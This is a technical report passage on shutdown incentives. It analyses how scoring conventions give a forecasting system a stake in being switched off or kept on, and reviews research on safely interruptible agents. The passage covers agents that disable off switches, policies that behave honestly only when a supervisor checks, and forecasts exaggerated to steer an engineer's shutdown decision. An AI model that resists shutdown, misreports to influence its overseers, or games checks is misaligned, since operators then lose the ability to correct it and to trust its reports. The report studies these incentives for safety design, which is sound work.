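Masking cut-off answers also led to longer answers in other training runs. Li and colleagues found that the more cut-off answers they masked, the faster answers grew towards the limit, and masking 30% of them produced growth comparable to masking all. *Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for reasoning models, reports longer answers with masking at a limit of 20,000 tokens. It adds that at such a high limit the mask mostly removes unproductive answers, so masking may do less harm there than at a tight limit.

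A learner that chooses between actions can end up choosing the wrong one. In a footnote to *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to bias the learner, and they point to a small decision process as an example. The agent first chooses action *a* or action *b*. Action *b* is worth *γ*/2, where *γ* is the discount factor. Action *a* leads to a state from which the agent moves by chance to a good branch or a bad one. That state is worth 1/3 on average, so *a* is worth *γ*/3 and *b* is the better choice.

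Now suppose an operator interrupts the agent every time it enters the bad branch, and the developers delete those episodes. In the remaining data, *a* always leads to the good branch, which is worth 2/3. The agent estimates the value of *a* at 2*γ*/3, above the *γ*/2 for *b*, and switches to *a*. It then enters the bad branch more often, so the operator has to interrupt it more often. More data won't correct the mistake, because the deleted episodes are the only evidence against *a*. The bias also remains if the operator interrupts with a constant probability slightly below 1, which leaves a few bad episodes in the data.

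For a predictor, a run of hard questions corresponds to the bad branch. If high forecasts lead to shutdowns and the data team deletes the interrupted weeks, a predictor whose forecasts get it shut down before hard weeks end will look accurate in the record.

### The general condition

The example generalises to any stopping rule that responds smoothly to the forecast. The derivation is again original, though it uses only the definition of the Brier loss. Let *s*(*p*) be the chance of shutdown after a report of *p*, let *c* be the total that the convention enters for the missing forecasts, and let *R* be the expected loss on those forecasts if the system stays on. Assume that the data team scores the current forecast in either case and that the report changes neither *q*, *c* nor *R*. The expected total is then

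(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) + *s*(*p*)*c* + (1 − *s*(*p*))*R*.

Its slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*) + *s*′(*p*)(*c* − *R*), where *s*′(*p*) is the slope of the shutdown probability. The second term is the pull on the report: **the slope of the shutdown probability, times the gap between the fill value and the expected remaining loss**. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

*p* = *q* + *s*′(*p*)(*R* − *c*) / 2.

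The pull disappears if the engineer ignores the forecast, because the slope is then zero. It also disappears if the fill value equals the expected remaining loss. If the engineer reacts to low forecasts instead of high ones, the slope changes sign. In the example, shutting down with probability 1 − *p* would move the best report under the plain sum from 0.525 to 0.275.

Even a weak influence on the shutdown decision matters, because small misreports add very little loss. Under a strictly proper rule with a smooth expected loss, the loss curve is flat at the honest report, so a small departure adds almost nothing, while the change in the chance of shutdown is proportional to the departure. In the example, overstating the risk by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the expected loss through inaccuracy and removes 0.0025 by changing the chance of shutdown. The same reasoning applies to the logarithmic loss.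 If the second forecast is an honest 0.5, with an expected logarithmic loss of 0.693, and missing steps add no loss, the best first report is about 0.57.

A long remaining episode makes the gap larger. On the Wednesday of the load-test week, the predictor believes that the pump will fail with probability 0.02, and four forecasts with a total expected loss of 1.00 lie ahead. If missing days add nothing and the chance of shutdown that day rises steadily from 5% at a forecast of 0 to 30% at a forecast of 1, the slope is 0.25 and the best report is 0.145, seven times the honest figure. (This assumes that the engineer reacts only to Wednesday's forecast. Otherwise *R* must also allow for later shutdowns.)

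Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar bound for forecasts that influence the event itself. The gap between the best report and the true probability is at most the strength of the influence times the slope of the honest forecaster's expected score, divided by that score's curvature. They also show that, under mild conditions, a report that maximises the expected score is almost never exactly accurate. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in their simulations. For a yes-or-no event with limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. In the shutdown case, the data team can also remove the pull entirely by setting the fill value, which is separate from the scoring rule, to the expected remaining loss.

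A threshold has no useful slope, so we have to compare expected losses directly. Suppose the engineer switches the system off whenever a forecast exceeds 0.4. If missing steps add nothing, a predictor with a belief *q* below 0.4 can report a figure just above 0.4. This adds about (0.4 − *q*)² to the expected loss on the current forecast and removes *R*, the expected loss on the remaining forecasts. With one forecast of expected loss 0.25 still to come, the misreport lowers the total for every belief from 0 to 0.4. If the remaining forecast has an expected loss of only 0.02, the misreport lowers the total only for beliefs above about 0.26. With a fill value of 1 and a remaining loss of 0.25, the best report never exceeds 0.4, even if the predictor is certain that the pump will fail.

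In the closest published model, from Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), an expert has a personal stake in the decision that a forecast triggers. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it. Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain when it is just below the threshold.

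Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal for such an expert if and only if it is a proper score minus the value to the expert of the decision taken. The expert doesn't have to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as the mayor promises to deduct that value for whichever decision she makes. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction generally weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

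In the two-forecast example, the predictor's stake comes from the scoring convention. The matching deduction cancels the difference of 0.25 between running on and stopping, as does a fill value of 0.25.

Boutilier also bounds how far the expert will misreport if the decision maker knows the expert's stake only roughly. If she knows the value of each decision to within an interval of width *δ* and estimates all the values in the same way (always at the midpoint, for example), the expert's best report differs from its true forecast by at most √(2*δ*/*m*), where *m* measures how sharply the scoring rule curves. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier loss, *m* is 2, so the bound is √*δ*. An uncertainty of 0.01 in the stake could therefore shift a forecast by up to 0.1 near a threshold. The shift is smaller under a smooth stopping rule. With a slope of 1, as in the example, an error of 0.01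 in the fill value moves the best report by only 0.005.

### When a convention is shutdown-neutral

A scoring convention is **shutdown-neutral** for a given predictor if changing the chance of shutdown does not change its expected loss. In full, let *h* be everything the predictor knows at a moment when the operator could interrupt, including its latest report, and let *T* be the total that the data team will record for the episode. The convention is neutral if, for every such *h*,

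E[*T* | *h*, shutdown] = E[*T* | *h*, no shutdown],

where E stands for the expected value under the predictor's beliefs, given how it will forecast if it stays on. When the total is a sum of losses and fill values, and a shutdown leaves the losses already incurred unchanged, this reduces to *c* = *R* at every *h*. Under deletion there is no entry for an interrupted episode, and the average *A* takes its place in the comparison.

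The condition must hold for every such *h*, not only on average. Suppose the remaining loss is 0.05 in half of all episodes (the easy ones) and 0.25 in the other half (the hard ones), and the data team enters the average, 0.15, for each interruption. If the predictor can tell which kind of episode it is in, a shutdown lowers its loss by 0.10 in a hard episode and raises it by 0.10 in an easy one. With the engineer's stopping rule from the example, the best report for a belief of 0.4 is then 0.45 in a hard episode and 0.35 in an easy one.

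Neutrality also depends on the predictor's skill. A fill value of 0.25 is neutral for a predictor that can only report 0.50 on the second day. If the plant installs the vibration sensor and the expected loss on that day drops to 0.09, a shutdown adds 0.16 to the predictor's expected loss. This gives the predictor an incentive to stay on, and its best first report falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Finding fill values that stay neutral as the predictor's skill changes is a separate design problem.

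A weaker property than neutrality is that honest reporting stays optimal. Neutrality implies this as long as the data team always scores the current forecast and the report doesn't change the event, the fill value or the expected loss on later forecasts. But honest reporting can also be optimal without neutrality. Under the licence-expiry rule, it is optimal with any fixed fill value, even though a shutdown still lowers the predictor's loss under a plain sum.

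The same happens when crossing the threshold would add more loss than it saves. A predictor that believes the chance of failure is 0.02 would add about 0.14 to its expected loss from inaccuracy by reporting just above the engineer's threshold of 0.4. If crossing the threshold could save it only 0.02, its best report is honest. With four load-test days ahead, crossing could save it 1.00, and its best report would be just above 0.4. The convention gives the predictor a stake in shutdown on both schedules, but on the easier one the stake is too small to change the report. A data team that tested the predictor only in easy weeks would find honest forecasts and could wrongly conclude that it had no stake in shutdown.

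Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also miss an incentive if the predictor makes conditional forecasts, one for each decision the operator might take. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call such a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every decision that has a positive chance of being taken once the forecast is out. It may still be wrong about a decision that the forecast prevents. Suppose a predictor's figure for "the system stays on" is so alarming that the engineer always shuts the system down. Nobody can check that figure, so the record could show perfect accuracy even though a false forecast caused every shutdown.

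## What do the results on safely interruptible agents show, and what carries over to predictors?

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied a version of this problem before anyone studied it in predictors. An agent that collects reward over time may learn to avoid or seek its operator's interruptions, because they change how much it collects. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent both behaviours, and proved that some standard algorithms already do.

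"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors. The designers chose the right reward for the task, but the robot cannot tell the person's interventions from the task itself.

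### Interruption as an imposed policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, given what it has seen so far. Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's observations alone and temporarily replace its policy instead. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", as if it had chosen those actions itself. If π is the agent's own policy (the base policy) and π_INT is the interruption policy, the agent takes action *a* after history *h* with probability

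*θI*(*h*) π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − *θI*(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*).

Here *I*(*h*), a number from 0 to 1, expresses whether the situation calls for an interruption, and *θ* caps the chance that the interruption takes effect. Both belong to the agent's program, not to its environment. *θ* is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it. An agent that always obeyed from the start might never try the other actions in places where the operator always interrupts. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let *θ* start below 1 and rise towards it.

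The definition of safe interruptibility compares two ways of continuing the history that the interrupted learner has produced up to time *t*, both without further interruptions. One follows the learner's base policy and the other follows the best policy for that environment. The base policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the gap between their expected discounted rewards tends to zero as *t* grows, and in the weak sense if the average of the gaps up to time *t* tends to zero. This has to hold for every interruption policy and every function *I*, with some sequence of *θ* that tends to 1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, put the aim more simply, saying that the agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again.

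An agent that earns as much as possible *despite* the interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action *a* earns 1 and takes it to state 2. There *a* earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns 0. Starting from state 1:

- Always choosing *a*, with no interruptions, is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.
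- Always choosing *a*, with *θ* at 0.5 or more, is worth less than 1.75.
- Always choosing *b* is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

The agent that maximises its actual reward therefore chooses *b* forever. It never enters state 2, so the operator never gets to interrupt it. It earns 0.2 less at every step than it could without interruptions, and more experience does not close that gap.

By contrast, the policy that is best without interruptions passes the test trivially, so designers could train an agent without interrupting it and add the button afterwards. The theorems matter for agents that keep learning while operators interrupt them.

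### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, with reward *r* and next state *s*′, the algorithm moves the relevant entry towards a target. The targets differ in one term:

- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum runs over all actions *a*′ available in the next state.
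- Sarsa uses *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next.
- Safe-Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's repair, uses the same formula as Sarsa but draws *a*′ from the base policy, even if an interruption made the agent do something else.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including when it is interrupted.

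The two-state example shows the difference. When an interruption forces *b* in state 2, the Q-learner records the zero against *b* there. Its target for *a* in state 1 uses the best entry for state 2, which is 2, for *a*. The target is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, compared with 1.9 for choosing *b* once and the best actions afterwards, so the Q-learner keeps choosing *a*. These table entries follow from the update rules and do not appear in the paper.

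Sarsa's target uses the entry for *b* whenever the operator has forced *b*, which is nearly always the case as *θ* approaches 1. That entry can't exceed 1, because *b* earns no immediate reward and no state is worth more than 2. Sarsa therefore estimates the value of action *a* in state 1 as at most 1.5, and settles on *b*. Safe-Sarsa avoids this mistake because its target never uses the forced action.

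### What the theorems require

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and suitably shrinking learning rates. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, but in the long run choose the action it rates best. It can explore only on steps where no interruption takes effect, so the need for exploration limits how fast *θ* can rise.

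Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that work. One sets *θ* to 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* counts the visits to the current state, and the other sets it to 1 − *c*/ln *t*, where *t* counts all steps. In both, *c* is above 0 and at most 1. With *c* = 1, the first schedule reaches 0.99 after 10,000 visits to a state. The second reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps, but doesn't reach 0.99 until about step 10⁴³. A smaller *c* makes the button reliable sooner but leaves the agent fewer free steps in which to explore. Until *θ* is close to 1, pressing the button sometimes has no effect, which is a drawback early in training, when an operator may need it most.

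*Safely Interruptible Agents* also proves a result for a far more general learner, an ideal agent that no computer could run. This agent works through a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, but occasionally it explores at random for a while. With *θ* = 1 − 1/ln(*t* + 1), it is safely interruptible in the weak sense. To get this result, the paper makes the agent explore more often than it did in its original design. The original design would have needed *θ* = 1 − 1/ln ln *t*, which first reaches 0.9 at a step whose number has more than 9,000 digits.

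The universal result shows that at least one ideal learner does not resist shutdown in a very wide class of environments. This counters the common argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. But this learner is designed to learn what would be optimal without interruptions, unlike an agent built to maximise the reward it will actually receive.

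Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a further limit in *Interruptibility*. The method changes what an agent learns after an interruption, but it does not cover an agent that works out, before anyone has ever switched it off, that it must keep running to achieve a future outcome it is pursuing. This limit is especially relevant to a predictor, because foreseeing events such as its own shutdown may be part of its task.

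Orseau and Armstrong left open whether *θ* could rise faster and whether every kind of algorithm has a safe variant. They singled out policy search, which adjusts a policy directly according to how much reward it earns and need not keep a table of values that could be repaired. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, wrote that it is generally not too hard to find a method that fits any particular agent.

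### Several learners, and a deceived one

When there are several agents, interrupting one can affect what another learns. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty for doing so, because Adam then never brakes. Adam's brakes still work, but he is now afraid to use them, even if there is snow on the road.

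Bob's car behaves much like a predictor that sways its operator. It creates a situation in which the person with the authority to interrupt it decides not to, as a forecast of 0.025 does in the two-forecast example. The car does not resist the interruption itself.

Agents that adapt to each other may never settle on a best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the long-run definition with one about single updates. The distribution of the next estimates, given the current estimates, the state and the action, must not depend on *θ*. The agents must also keep exploring everything as *θ* tends to 1. Learners that observe every agent's action meet this definition if they use a rule such as Q-learning. Learners that observe only their own actions do not, because they cannot distinguish another agent's interruptions from randomness in the environment.

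The proof of that failure uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. If interruptions keep forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that choosing 0 rarely earns the reward, even though the game itself hasn't changed. The remedy is to signal to every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to drop those steps from the data.

Dropping the interrupted steps does not introduce a bias here, unlike dropping data in the examples of deleted episodes above. In this model, given the state and the joint action, the reward and the next state are statistically independent of whether an interruption took place. The remaining steps are therefore a fair sample of what happens without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that if operators could label a step as interrupted after seeing where it led, they could make the agent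 believe that some state was unreachable.

Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a further complication, an adversary who tampers with the agent's perception. In their example, an action that is correct in one state incurs a penalty of 30 in another, and the operator can interrupt the agent only in the first. If the adversary makes the second state look like the first, an agent that always takes the action it rates best will repeat the penalized action where the operator can't interrupt it. An agent that keeps some randomness in its choices can escape. Designers must therefore trade off the probability of acting optimally against the probability of escaping such a trap.

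The lasting randomness also lets *θ* rise faster. If the base policy always gives every action some chance, *θ* can follow 1 − *c*/*n* instead of 1 − *c*/√*n*, and so reach 0.99 after about 100 visits to a state instead of 10,000. Åslund and colleagues left open how to build a safe version of Sarsa(λ), a common variant that passes each reward back over many earlier steps.

### What the experiments found

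In an early experiment, Richard Möhn tested interruptions on the cart-pole task, in which a learner moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. He ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right, and checked whether Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning learned to stay left. In his first report, he concluded that the interruptions noticeably influenced both algorithms.

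The measurement had a flaw, however. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line, come back and add more time on the right to its count, while an interrupted cart that behaved identically up to the crossing could not. Posting as rmoehn, Möhn explained that once the count stopped at the first crossing, a push to the left was no longer obvious. The revised experiment used ten times as much data:

| Algorithm | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted |
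|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

Both means are further left with interruptions, but the positions vary by about 0.4 to 0.5 around them, and Möhn reported ending up with "more questions than answers". Even if the shift is real, the Q-learning result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the interruption ended the episode with a reward of 0, which made it an event in the agent's world rather than a policy imposed on it. Möhn also had not applied the schedule for *θ*.

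*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a cleaner test among its small grid environments for safety problems. An agent can reach a goal directly by crossing an interruption tile, which may freeze it, or first take a detour to a button that disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives figures for a version in which the tile freezes the agent in half of all episodes. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if the agent isn't interrupted, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. If a frozen agent earns nothing, the direct route earns 21 on average, so an agent that maximises its actual reward will disable the tile.

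Leike and colleagues found that Q-learning ignored such interference and Sarsa took account of it, and suggested that this was because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. They prove that whenever the action an agent carries out may differ from the one its policy chose, the agent's behaviour depends on the objective that its algorithm satisfies in the long run. Virtual Sarsa, their generalisation of Safe-Sarsa, is on-policy but converges to the same behaviour as Q-learning.

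In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor checks the agent in simulation. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and the real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor looks up what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this task and on two of the gridworlds. In the second gridworld, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic.

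| Algorithm | Task chosen | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploit | Yes | No |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa never avoid the supervisor's check, because they learn as if nobody could override them. Ordinary Sarsa anticipates overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it avoids the task where the supervisor would stop it. Evolution strategies, a form of policy search, keep the policies that earn the most reward, which produces an agent that behaves well when the supervisor is checking and exploits the flaw when the supervisor isn't.

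This is discouraging for policy search. Black-box methods that select policies by total reward will, if they succeed, find policies that account for interruptions, including policies that prevent them. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable in the supervisor task, even though they earn the least reward, because they exploit the flaw openly and so alert the supervisor to it.

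The last two columns of the table show that the algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, and those that avoid the whisky disable the switch. An algorithm that disregards interference with its actions does so whether the interference comes from a supervisor or from its own drunkenness. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can get an algorithm to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating the supervisor's interventions as overrides and the whisky's effect as part of the environment, but only if they can separate the two.

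### Carrying the update rules over to a predictor

The analysis from here on is original to this report. A predictor's action is its report, and its reward is the negative of its loss. An interruption replaces some of an agent's actions while the agent keeps running, whereas an engineer who switches off a predictor imposes a policy of silence until the end of the episode.

Many predictors learn from the loss on each forecast separately. This is the same as setting the discount factor *γ* to zero, so all the targets above reduce to the immediate reward and include no future return. In the two-forecast example, such a predictor learns to report the honest figure of 0.4. The data team's entry for the missing forecast doesn't change this, because the update for the first forecast doesn't use it.

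Interruptions can still change what such a predictor learns, by changing which days it sees. If the engineer usually switches it off before load tests, few load tests will appear in its training data. If the predictor keeps a separate table entry for every situation, the missing days only delay learning. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so the missing days may distort its other forecasts too. El Mhamdi and colleagues similarly worry that an agent's network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agent into.

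A predictor that minimises its total loss over an episode has to estimate the loss still to come, and here the choice of update matters. Suppose that missing forecasts add nothing to the total. A Sarsa-style learner follows what actually happens after each report. It finds that high reports often lead to silence and no further loss, and it learns to report 0.525, the figure found earlier for a plain sum. A Q-learning-style learner uses its estimate of the loss on the second forecast, 0.25, whether or not the engineer let it make that forecast. Its target for a report of *p* is

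(*p* − 0.4)² + 0.24 + 0.25,

which is lowest at 0.4. If each missing forecast counts as a loss of 1, the Sarsa-style learner moves to 0.025 and the Q-learning-style learner stays at 0.4. Off-policy learning in effect supplies the neutral fill value from the learner's own estimates.

This works only if the predictor cannot choose to stay silent. Otherwise silence, with a loss of 0, is its best option on the second day, and it learns to stay silent whenever it can. The exploration condition also carries over. If reports near 1 always led to a shutdown, the data team would never observe the loss that follows them. So in some episodes the predictor must keep forecasting after the engineer has decided to switch it off, just as *θ* must stay below 1 during an agent's training.

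The guarantee also covers only the learner's own updates. If a data team trains several predictors this way and keeps the one with the lowest recorded total, it has added a round of policy search that the guarantee doesn't cover, and the recorded total still rewards a report of 0.525.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Some predictors learn long-range forecasts from their own later ones. Suppose such a predictor is asked on Monday whether a pump will fail by Friday. On Tuesday, before the outcome is known, it makes a new forecast using the extra day's information and moves its estimate for situations like Monday's towards that forecast. Q-learning and Sarsa make the same kind of update, but they estimate future reward rather than the probability of an event.

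Suppose the engineer tosses a coin on Monday at noon and switches the system off if it comes up heads. If the system stays on, its warnings bring mechanics to the pump, and the pump fails by Friday with probability 0.1. If the system is switched off, the probability is 0.3. Averaged over all weeks, it is 0.2.

An off-policy learner updates its Monday estimate towards what it would have forecast on Tuesday if it had still been running, and arrives at 0.1. Dropping the interrupted weeks gives the same figure, because the coin has nothing to do with the pump. An on-policy learner includes what happened in the weeks when the system was off, and arrives at 0.2.

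The off-policy answer is the safe one for an agent in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, but it is wrong for a predictor asked whether the pump will fail. The figure of 0.1 is the correct probability of a failure if the system stays on, and anyone who reads it as the plant's actual risk will underestimate that risk by half.

The error is largest when the question concerns the shutdown itself. Suppose somebody asks on Monday whether the predictor will still be running on Friday, and the true probability is 0.5. A predictor that forecasts as if nobody will ever interrupt it answers 1. Its expected Brier loss is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 0.5, and its expected logarithmic loss is infinite.

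A safely interruptible agent can assume it will never be interrupted because it uses that assumption only to choose actions. In the two-state example, it keeps choosing *a* even though operators do interrupt it, so it collects less than 1.75 when it could have had 1.8. The designers accept that small loss of reward to get an agent that doesn't avoid its operators. A predictor can't make the same trade, because its only output is statements about the actual world, and these have to be accurate. If it treats interruptions as impossible, its forecasts will mislead everyone who relies on them.

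### Neutrality without ignorance

A predictor can be shutdown-neutral without making the mistake, because neutrality concerns only its expected total loss and doesn't restrict how likely it thinks a shutdown is. In the two-forecast example with a fill value of 0.25, an honest predictor expects a total loss of 0.49 whether it gives the shutdown a probability of 0 or 0.9, so it can report 0.9 when asked without having a stake in the answer.

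The data team needs two estimates that treat interruptions differently. The predictor's reported probabilities should reflect the world as it is, with shutdowns included at their actual frequency. The remaining loss credited to an interrupted episode should reflect what would have happened if the predictor had stayed on. A single off-policy update applied to everything would not keep these estimates separate, much as the algorithms in the gridworlds could not ignore the off switch without also ignoring the whisky.

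A behavioural test may not distinguish an agent that is neutral about interruption from one that doesn't recognise it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the off-switch gridworld without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure of safety, where the estimated maximum is about 40, while GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.92. Çağatan and Zhao found from Qwen's reasoning that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Its good score depended on this mistake, so the score doesn't show what the model would do if it understood the tile's purpose.

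For a predictor, the equivalent would be a forecast that doesn't vary with the stopping rule because the predictor has never learned that the rule exists. Its reports might be honest for years and then shift once a maintenance manual in its training data describes the engineer's threshold. Asking the predictor for the probability of its own shutdown would help to show whether it is ignorant of the rule. If it gives an accurate figure and its forecasts of the pump are still unbiased, ignorance is no longer a likely explanation.

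Orseau and Armstrong also saw limits to keeping an agent ignorant of interruptions. They leave open the case of an agent that its operators interrupt every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, or that gets advance notice of an interruption. They want such an agent not to resist, but also to arrange its work to minimise the harm from the interruption, and they suspect that this may need a completely different solution. The plant's predictor faces the same problem if it knows on Monday that its licence expires on Wednesday. Its forecasts for the rest of the week should account for the plant running without its warnings once the licence expires.

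## What if shutdown also changes the event being predicted?

Shutting down a predictor can make the event it is predicting easier or harder to predict. The predictor then has a stake in the shutdown decision, because the decision affects its loss even when the data team scores every forecast. Using a fill value for missing forecasts doesn't remove that stake, because no forecast is missing.

Suppose the plant's predictor makes a single forecast on Monday, the probability of a coolant leak that week. If the report is 0.3 or more, the engineer switches the system off and calls in human inspectors. A leak has probability 0.2 if the system keeps running and 0.01 if the inspectors take over. The fault log runs all week in both cases. (This example and the calculations based on it are original, not published results.)

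| Report | Engineer's decision | Probability of a leak | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Keep running | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| 0.20 | Keep running | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | Shut down | 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.365 |
| 0.50 | Shut down | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The honest report is 0.2, because it keeps the system running and the probability of a leak is then 0.2. A report of 0.3 brings in inspectors, and the probability is then 0.01. The report of 0.3 has a lower expected loss under both scoring rules, even though it is wrong by 0.29. That error adds 0.084 to the Brier loss, but the outcome of an inspected week is so predictable that the remaining loss is only 0.010. A report of 0.01 would have an even lower loss in an inspected week, but a report that low doesn't bring in the inspectors.

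The predictor does better by misreporting only if the threshold is below about 0.40 under the Brier loss, or 0.39 under the logarithmic loss. Above that, it would have to exaggerate so much that an honest report would give it a lower loss.

The system can also have an incentive to stay on. Suppose its warnings prevent leaks, so that a leak has probability 0.1 if the system runs and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the engineer switches it off at any report of 0.08 or more. The only report that equals the leak probability it leads to is 0.3, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. A report just under 0.08 keeps the system running and has an expected loss of about 0.09.

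The data team may not notice the exaggeration in the first example. Over many such weeks, leaks would follow only 1% of the forecasts of 0.3, which looks like poor calibration. But the team would also expect a low leak rate after an honest warning that brought in the inspectors. To tell exaggeration from an honest warning, they need to know how often leaks occur when the system keeps running.

### Reports that match their own consequences

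Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event after the predictor reports *p*. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and they use fixed points as their standard of honesty. If *f* is continuous, there is at least one fixed point. If changing the report always moves the probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change, there is exactly one.

A threshold makes *f* jump, so there may be no fixed point. Suppose the leak had probability 0.35 with the system running. Any report below 0.3 would then be too low, and any report of 0.3 or more would bring in the inspectors and be far too high. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example about Covid-19. If policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak, every forecast is wrong.

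There may also be several fixed points. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Reporting any of them is honest, but their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predictor has a reason to avoid the middle one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under any proper scoring rule, the fixed point with the best expected score is always either the highest or the lowest.

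This matters most when the question is about the shutdown itself. Suppose the engineer asks for the probability *p* that he will switch the system off this week, treats the answer as advice, and shuts it down with that probability. Every report is then a fixed point, with an expected Brier loss of *p*(1 − *p*). The loss is zero at both 0 and 1, so the predictor can choose either outcome and be perfectly accurate.

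Adding a term to the scoring rule that depends only on the outcome can break this tie. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives general forms of the logarithmic and quadratic rules that include an arbitrary term for each outcome. These terms don't affect honesty when the forecast can't affect the outcome. But if the data team subtracts 1 from the loss whenever a shutdown occurs, the expected loss in this example becomes −*p*², and the predictor does best by reporting that shutdown is certain.

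### Why the best report is usually not a fixed point

The expected Brier loss of a report that influences the event is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. At a fixed point, the first term and its slope are both zero, so a small misreport again barely increases that term. The second term has slope *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*f*(*p*)), where *f*′ measures how strongly the report influences the event. Unless the influence is zero or the event's probability is exactly 1/2, the predictor can lower its loss by moving away from the fixed point.

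Setting the total slope to zero gives the size of the error for a best report between 0 and 1:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½).

Suppose the engineer reacts gradually and shuts the system down with probability equal to the report, *p*. The probability of a leak is then 0.2 − 0.19*p*. The report equals the leak probability at the fixed point, 0.168, but the best report is 0.214, which leads to a leak probability of 0.159. The gap between that report and the leak probability is about 0.054, which is the report's influence, 0.19, times its distance from one half.

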